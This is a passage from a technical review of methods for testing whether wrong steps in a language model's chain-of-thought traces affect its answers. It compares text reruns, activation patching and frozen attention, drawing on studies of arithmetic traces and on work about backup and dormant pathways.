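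For a wrong step, the cause is the error, the mediator is the activation the experimenter copies, and the outcome is the model's preference between 18 and 20. Noising measures the natural, or "pure", indirect effect, which is 1 point in the table. Denoising measures the "total" indirect effect, which is 3 points. The difference of 2 points is the interaction between the activation and the rest of the run. Vig and colleagues found, to their surprise, that the direct and indirect effects added up to nearly the total effect, so the interaction was small. This may not hold for other tasks.

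The researchers also used this method to find where an effect was concentrated. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, each of which calculates its own attention weights. On one set of sentences about occupations, changing 10 heads had as much effect as changing all 144.

A model does no sampling when it reads a fixed text, so its activations are the same every time. The experimenter can combine any error with any activation and observe the result directly, without assumptions about how random noise in the mediator relates to noise in the outcome. Path patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda describe, even handles a later step that would have to take two values at once, because it sends the changed activation to one chosen component and the original to all the others.

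Patching is precise only about what the model does with one fixed text. It shows where the wrong value goes, but a text rerun is needed to see whether that value matters once the model is free to continue. A patch might show that the 14 strongly influences the next number, even though the model would usually write "no, that should be 12" a line later. Jia and Mu draw a similar distinction about their own text edits, which measure how tightly a trace constrains what follows, not whether the trace reflects the internal computation.

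Keeping the text fixed also avoids a problem Macar and colleagues found in reruns, where a removed idea can return later. But if the fixed text already contains "14 + 6 = 20", patching the first 14 may have no effect on the answer, because the wrong total remains in the text.

### An early case without access to activations

Tan (2023), in *Causal Abstraction for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Arithmetic Word Problems*, used text edits to test whether a model's behaviour matches a proposed causal model, a question other researchers had studied using activations. Tan tested three commercial models whose activations were not public, and derived the causal model from the trace. In one problem, a bush has 6 clusters of 20 raspberries and 67 loose ones. Tan changed "6 * 20 = 120" to "6 * 20 = 206" and had the model continue. It wrote "206 + 67 = 273", the answer that the edited trace implies.

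Across 27 problems on which all three models had written correct traces, edits to intermediate values produced the implied answer 60.3% of the time for GPT-3.5, 66.3% for Cohere's Command and 80.3% for Google's PaLM Bison. GPT-3.5 ignored many of the other edits and openly corrected some. These models are now mainly of historical interest, but a text edit can still show only that a model didn't follow the trace, not what it used instead. Tan suggested repeating the experiments on models with accessible activations.

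### Text edits in three-digit addition

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, combined both kinds of intervention on GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025. They built 256 traces in the model's usual format for adding three-digit numbers. For 111 + 435, the main part begins "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541" and adds the last 5 to reach 546. The trace repeats this sum twice before the final answer.

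The researchers first changed a number in the text and recorded the next value the model gave. For example, they changed the second 511 to 611 and checked whether the model completed "611 + 30 =" with 641, which matches the edit, or with the original 541. The model's answer matched the edit 39.3% of the time on average across five steps, and 21.1% of the time for the second addition, the step in this example. Even when the model only had to copy the final sum from the previous sentence, it copied the changed number only about half the time.

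The model then continued freely after an edit. Two annotators sorted 60 continuations into four categories, and a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled all 3,072.

| What the model did | Annotators | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the error and corrected it | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Carried the error through to a wrong answer | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Added a step that brought the sum back to the right answer | 10.0% | 15.7% |
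| Reached the wrong sum, then stated the right answer | 13.3% | 6.0% |

The 60 continuations came from only five addition problems, so the annotators' percentages are rough. The judge agreed with the annotators on 57 of the 60, but the researchers had adjusted its instructions until it did. By either count, few of these planted errors led to a wrong answer. The next value often changed to match an edit that the model would have corrected if allowed to continue, so a change in the next value can't establish that an error is load-bearing.

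### Patching and frozen attention

To find out why the model so often kept 541, Kang and colleagues changed the second 511 inside the model. They took the activations from a trace for a different addition problem, in which the new number was correct, and inserted them one layer at a time. The model mostly gave the changed sum when they patched layers 5 to 19, and mostly kept the original sum when they patched earlier or later layers.

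The late failures are unsurprising, since the model has probably already read the number by then. To explain the early failures, the researchers suggest that the early layers compare the number with the rest of the trace and mark it as doubtful, so that later layers rely on it less. A patch in a middle layer would overwrite that mark with activations from a trace where nothing was wrong.

In a follow-up, the researchers patched all layers up to a chosen one and got much the same results as with single layers, which supports this reading. The mark therefore seems to be in the activations of the changed number itself, where it appears around layer 4 or 5.

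Kang and colleagues next tested whether the edit changes which tokens the model attends to. They recorded attention patterns, the full sets of attention weights, from 20 other addition problems. They then forced those patterns onto the 256 edited traces, so that the edit could not change the model's attention.

| Attention while reading the edited trace | Next value matches the edit |
|---|---|
| Free to change | 21.1% |
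| Frozen, from traces with an edit | 14.7% |
| Frozen, from traces without an edit | 73.3% |

They conclude that the edit changes the mechanism it is meant to measure. In an unedited trace, the model may calculate 541 from the 511 just before it. When the experimenter changes the 511, the model uses other sources instead, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that it never used the 511.

### Does frozen attention force copying?

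Another possible explanation is that freezing attention forces the model to use whatever number it is given. The middle row of the table rules out the simplest version of this explanation, because freezing attention doesn't raise the rate when the attention patterns come from edited traces.

It doesn't rule out a narrower version. Patterns from unedited traces may direct the model mainly to the nearest number and keep it from reading elsewhere. The 73.3% would then show that this route *can* determine the sum when the others are blocked, but not how much the model relies on it in an unedited trace, where every route gives the same number.

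The edits also make copying hard to distinguish from addition, because they changed only the hundreds digit. The model can get from 541 to 641 by copying the new hundreds digit and leaving the rest alone. A better test would use only problems where adding the tens carries a 1 into the hundreds, since copying the digit would then give the wrong sum.

Freezing attention also has side effects. At the first addition, the model often wrote apparently random numbers close to the original or changed sum. When it copied the final sum, values matched less often under both kinds of frozen pattern. Kang and colleagues suspect that freezing damages the model's mechanisms in general.

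Two results that don't depend on freezing support their explanation. First, patches in middle layers succeeded. The second result involves a direction in the model's activations that earlier research had linked to backtracking and that Kang and colleagues interpret as doubt. Subtracting this direction from the changed number's activations at layer 12 raised the rate from 21.1% to 56.6%, while subtracting random directions had no meaningful effect. But the activations of edited numbers did not point in this direction on average, so the researchers call the result inconclusive about how the model marks a number.

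There is good evidence that the edit changes how the model processes this step. The 73.3% figure is weaker evidence of how strongly the model relies on the number in ordinary traces. The main results also cover only the second addition, and the patterns were less pronounced at most other steps.

### One changed copy or two

The trace contains 511 twice, once as the result of the first addition and once at the start of the next. In an appendix, Kang and colleagues report what happened when they changed different combinations of numbers in the text.

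| Numbers changed | Next value matches the edit |
|---|---|
| First 511 | 9.4% |
| Second 511 | 21.1% |
| Second 511 and both earlier statements of 111 + 400 | 58.8% |
| Both copies of 511 | 100% |

When the researchers changed both copies, giving "111 + 400 = 611, 611 + 30 =", the model always continued with 641, even though the first sum is false. The low rate after a single change therefore seems to come from the disagreement between the copies, not from false arithmetic alone. When the copies disagree, the model usually uses the original value, whichever copy was changed, so it must have a third source for that value, probably the numbers in the question.

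When a model itself makes an error such as "3 × 4 = 14", it normally copies the 14 into its next line, so the two copies agree. The row with both copies changed matches this case more closely. Changing only the second copy is more like a copying slip, such as "3 × 4 = 12, 14 + 6 =".

The same effect can distort corrections. If an experimenter corrects the first 14 but leaves a second 14 in place, the trace contradicts itself, and the model may respond to the contradiction. An ordinary text rerun avoids this because the model itself writes everything after the corrected step.

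The rates may not apply to other models or formats. With different instructions, and with a smaller DeepSeek model, most steps followed the edit either almost always or almost never.

### Patching between correct traces

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, reached a more favourable conclusion about traces. Their problems have the form "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", and the expected trace gives B = 5 and then A = 6.

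The first experiment used probes, small classifiers trained to read a value from the model's activations. The probes could read the value of A only 17.9% of the time before Qwen2.5-7B began its trace, but the rate rose to 97.4% during the trace. The model therefore seems to calculate the answer as it writes.

A probe can show that a value is present but not that the model uses it, so the researchers also patched activations. They took activations from a correct trace for one problem and inserted them into a correct trace for another, one equation and four layers at a time, and checked whether the model gave the first problem's answer. Across 2,000 problems, patches in the trace could change the answer, while patches in the question had little effect. The patches worked only in the equation the model was writing or in the most recent one that contained the necessary information.

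This result may be consistent with Kang and colleagues' finding that the model often fell back on other sources, because Kudo and colleagues replaced a whole equation's activations with those from a trace in which every line was right. Kang and colleagues' middle-layer patches, which also came from a correct trace, succeeded too. Both studies suggest that the model uses numbers from recent lines of a trace when nothing indicates that those lines might be wrong.

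The arithmetic study provides less evidence about errors. None of the patched traces contained a wrong step, the text stayed fixed, and the model generated only one token. The model also had three solved examples and could solve nearly every problem.

Kudo and colleagues examined some of a model's own errors, using only probes. When Llama3.2-3B gave a wrong answer, the probes had often read the correct value earlier in the run. The researchers don't know why the model lost it. Patching the earlier activations back in could show whether the model could still use the correct value.

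### Scores that fall along the trace

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured how much individual steps matter at different points in a trace. They put an error into a step, deleted everything after it, and compared the model's preference for the right answer with its preference after the clean trace. Despite the title, this is a text edit, and the researchers copied no activations. Their score is

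score = 100 × (clean lead − lead after the error) / |clean lead|,

where the lead is the right answer's logit minus that of its strongest rival, scaled so that models are comparable. A score of 100 means that the error wiped out the lead, and a negative score means that the lead grew. The table shows averages for 100 problems per task, all with correct answers in the clean version.

| Model | School word problems | Logic with invented categories |
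|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7 | 20.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 96.1 | 84.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 61.5 | −52.5 |

Gemma solved 99% of the logic problems, but its confidence in the right answer rose when a step was wrong. These errors would probably be inert, but the researchers did not let the model continue from them.

Ye and colleagues also report a "reasoning horizon" 70% to 85% of the way through a trace, after which further steps contribute little. Their evidence is weak. They define the horizon as the step with the highest score, so later scores are lower by definition. In their table, the peak came anywhere from 63% to 100% of the way through. In two of the nine combinations of model and task, it was the last step, so there were no later steps that could show a decline.

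They also acknowledge that deleting the later text leaves two possible explanations for a low score. The model may not use the step, or the earlier steps may already determine the answer.

Another of their results shows why probes need a causal test. In a bracket-matching task, a probe could read the number of open brackets from Gemma's activations 82% of the time, but the model solved none of the problems, so it did not turn that information into an answer.

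Probes can still help choose steps for closer study. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, trained probes to predict which steps of a correct trace the model could do without. The probes were right at least 80% of the time, compared with at most 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro reading the text. The comparison may favour the probes, because the step labels came from a method that also used the model's internal calculations. An error could also do harm even in a step that the model could do without.

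### Backup pathways and false negatives

Patching a component that normally does important work can have little effect on the output, because other components take over. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an example from a 2022 study by Kevin Wang and colleagues. GPT-2 small completes "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary", using attention heads that copy the name. When the researchers disabled those heads, others that normally do little began copying the name.

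McGrath and colleagues named this the "Hydra effect" in 2023. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the McGrath team found that the backup made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. At that rate, if a head normally adds 6 points to the right token's logit, disabling it would lower the logit by only about 1.8 points. The results would still show an effect, but the head would look much less important than it is.

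If a patch leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information may have been encoded elsewhere, or a backup component may have started working only because of the patch. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, gives the first explanation. Patching several components together, and in both directions, helps to tell the two apart.

Kang and colleagues argue that their result goes beyond ordinary backup, in which backup heads take over and the model's behaviour stays the same. In the addition problems, changing a single number was enough to cause the switch, and the switch determined whether the next line followed from the trace.

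### Dormant pathways and false positives

Patching can also lead to the opposite mistake. Makelov and colleagues (2024), cited by Kang and colleagues, showed that a patch can activate a pathway that plays no part in ordinary runs. The output changes, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that the patched activation normally causes the behaviour.

This can happen when the experimenter patches only one direction in the activations. Suppose two of the numbers inside the model are *a* and *b*:

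- *a* is −1 after "12" and +1 after "14", but no later part of the model reads it.
- *b* is 0 in both cases, but if it rose to 1, the model would write 20.

Neither number explains why the model writes 20 after the error. Suppose the experimenter patches the corrected run along the diagonal direction, in which *a* and *b* rise together. Matching the wrong run's position along that diagonal changes (*a*, *b*) from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The model then writes 20 because the patch raised *b*, even though *b* stays at 0 in both unpatched runs.

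Copying the whole activation avoids this fault, because it gives (1, 0), which does occur. The copied activation can still be unusual in combination with the rest of the run, so a control is useful. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) inserts random activations for comparison, while *Bypassing the Rationale* subtracts the effect of matched control patches from the effect of patching the trace's tokens. If the control changes the output as much as the real patch does, the result gives little evidence about the error.

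### Choosing between text reruns, transplants and patching

A text rerun should come first, because it is the only one of the three methods that directly tests whether an error is load-bearing. Starting with patching could produce a detailed account of an inert error. If the rerun shows an effect, a transplant can then show whether that effect runs through the later text, and patching can show which parts of the model carry the wrong value.

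The choice between patching and rerunning the text often depends on access to the model. A text rerun needs only a model that will continue from an edited trace, but patching needs access to the model's activations, which companies seldom give outsiders for their strongest models. The patching studies here used open models, most of them small, on short, regular problems.

Each patching test takes little compute because the model only processes existing text, without generating any. Covering 20 token positions in a 24-layer model takes 480 patched forward passes in one direction. The compute figures in the table are for the pen example, with 100 runs from each version of the step unless stated otherwise.

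| | Text rerun | Transplant | Activation patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Does correcting the error lower the rate of wrong answers? | How much of the effect runs through the later text? | Which layers, positions or components carry the wrong value? |
| Access needed | The model continues from an edited trace | The same, and the model answers immediately when asked | The model's activations |
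| Cost | 200 continuations; about 1,300 to estimate a near-zero effect to within 5 points | 200 later texts and 400 short answers | No continuations; 480 readings for 20 positions and 24 layers |
| Scope | Any error that has a correction, including a wrong plan | Errors followed by working that does not yet state the answer | Errors whose correction matches token by token; usually the next value only |
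| Typical failure | The model writes the error again after the correction | The later text contradicts the step above it | A backup pathway hides an effect, or a dormant one creates it |
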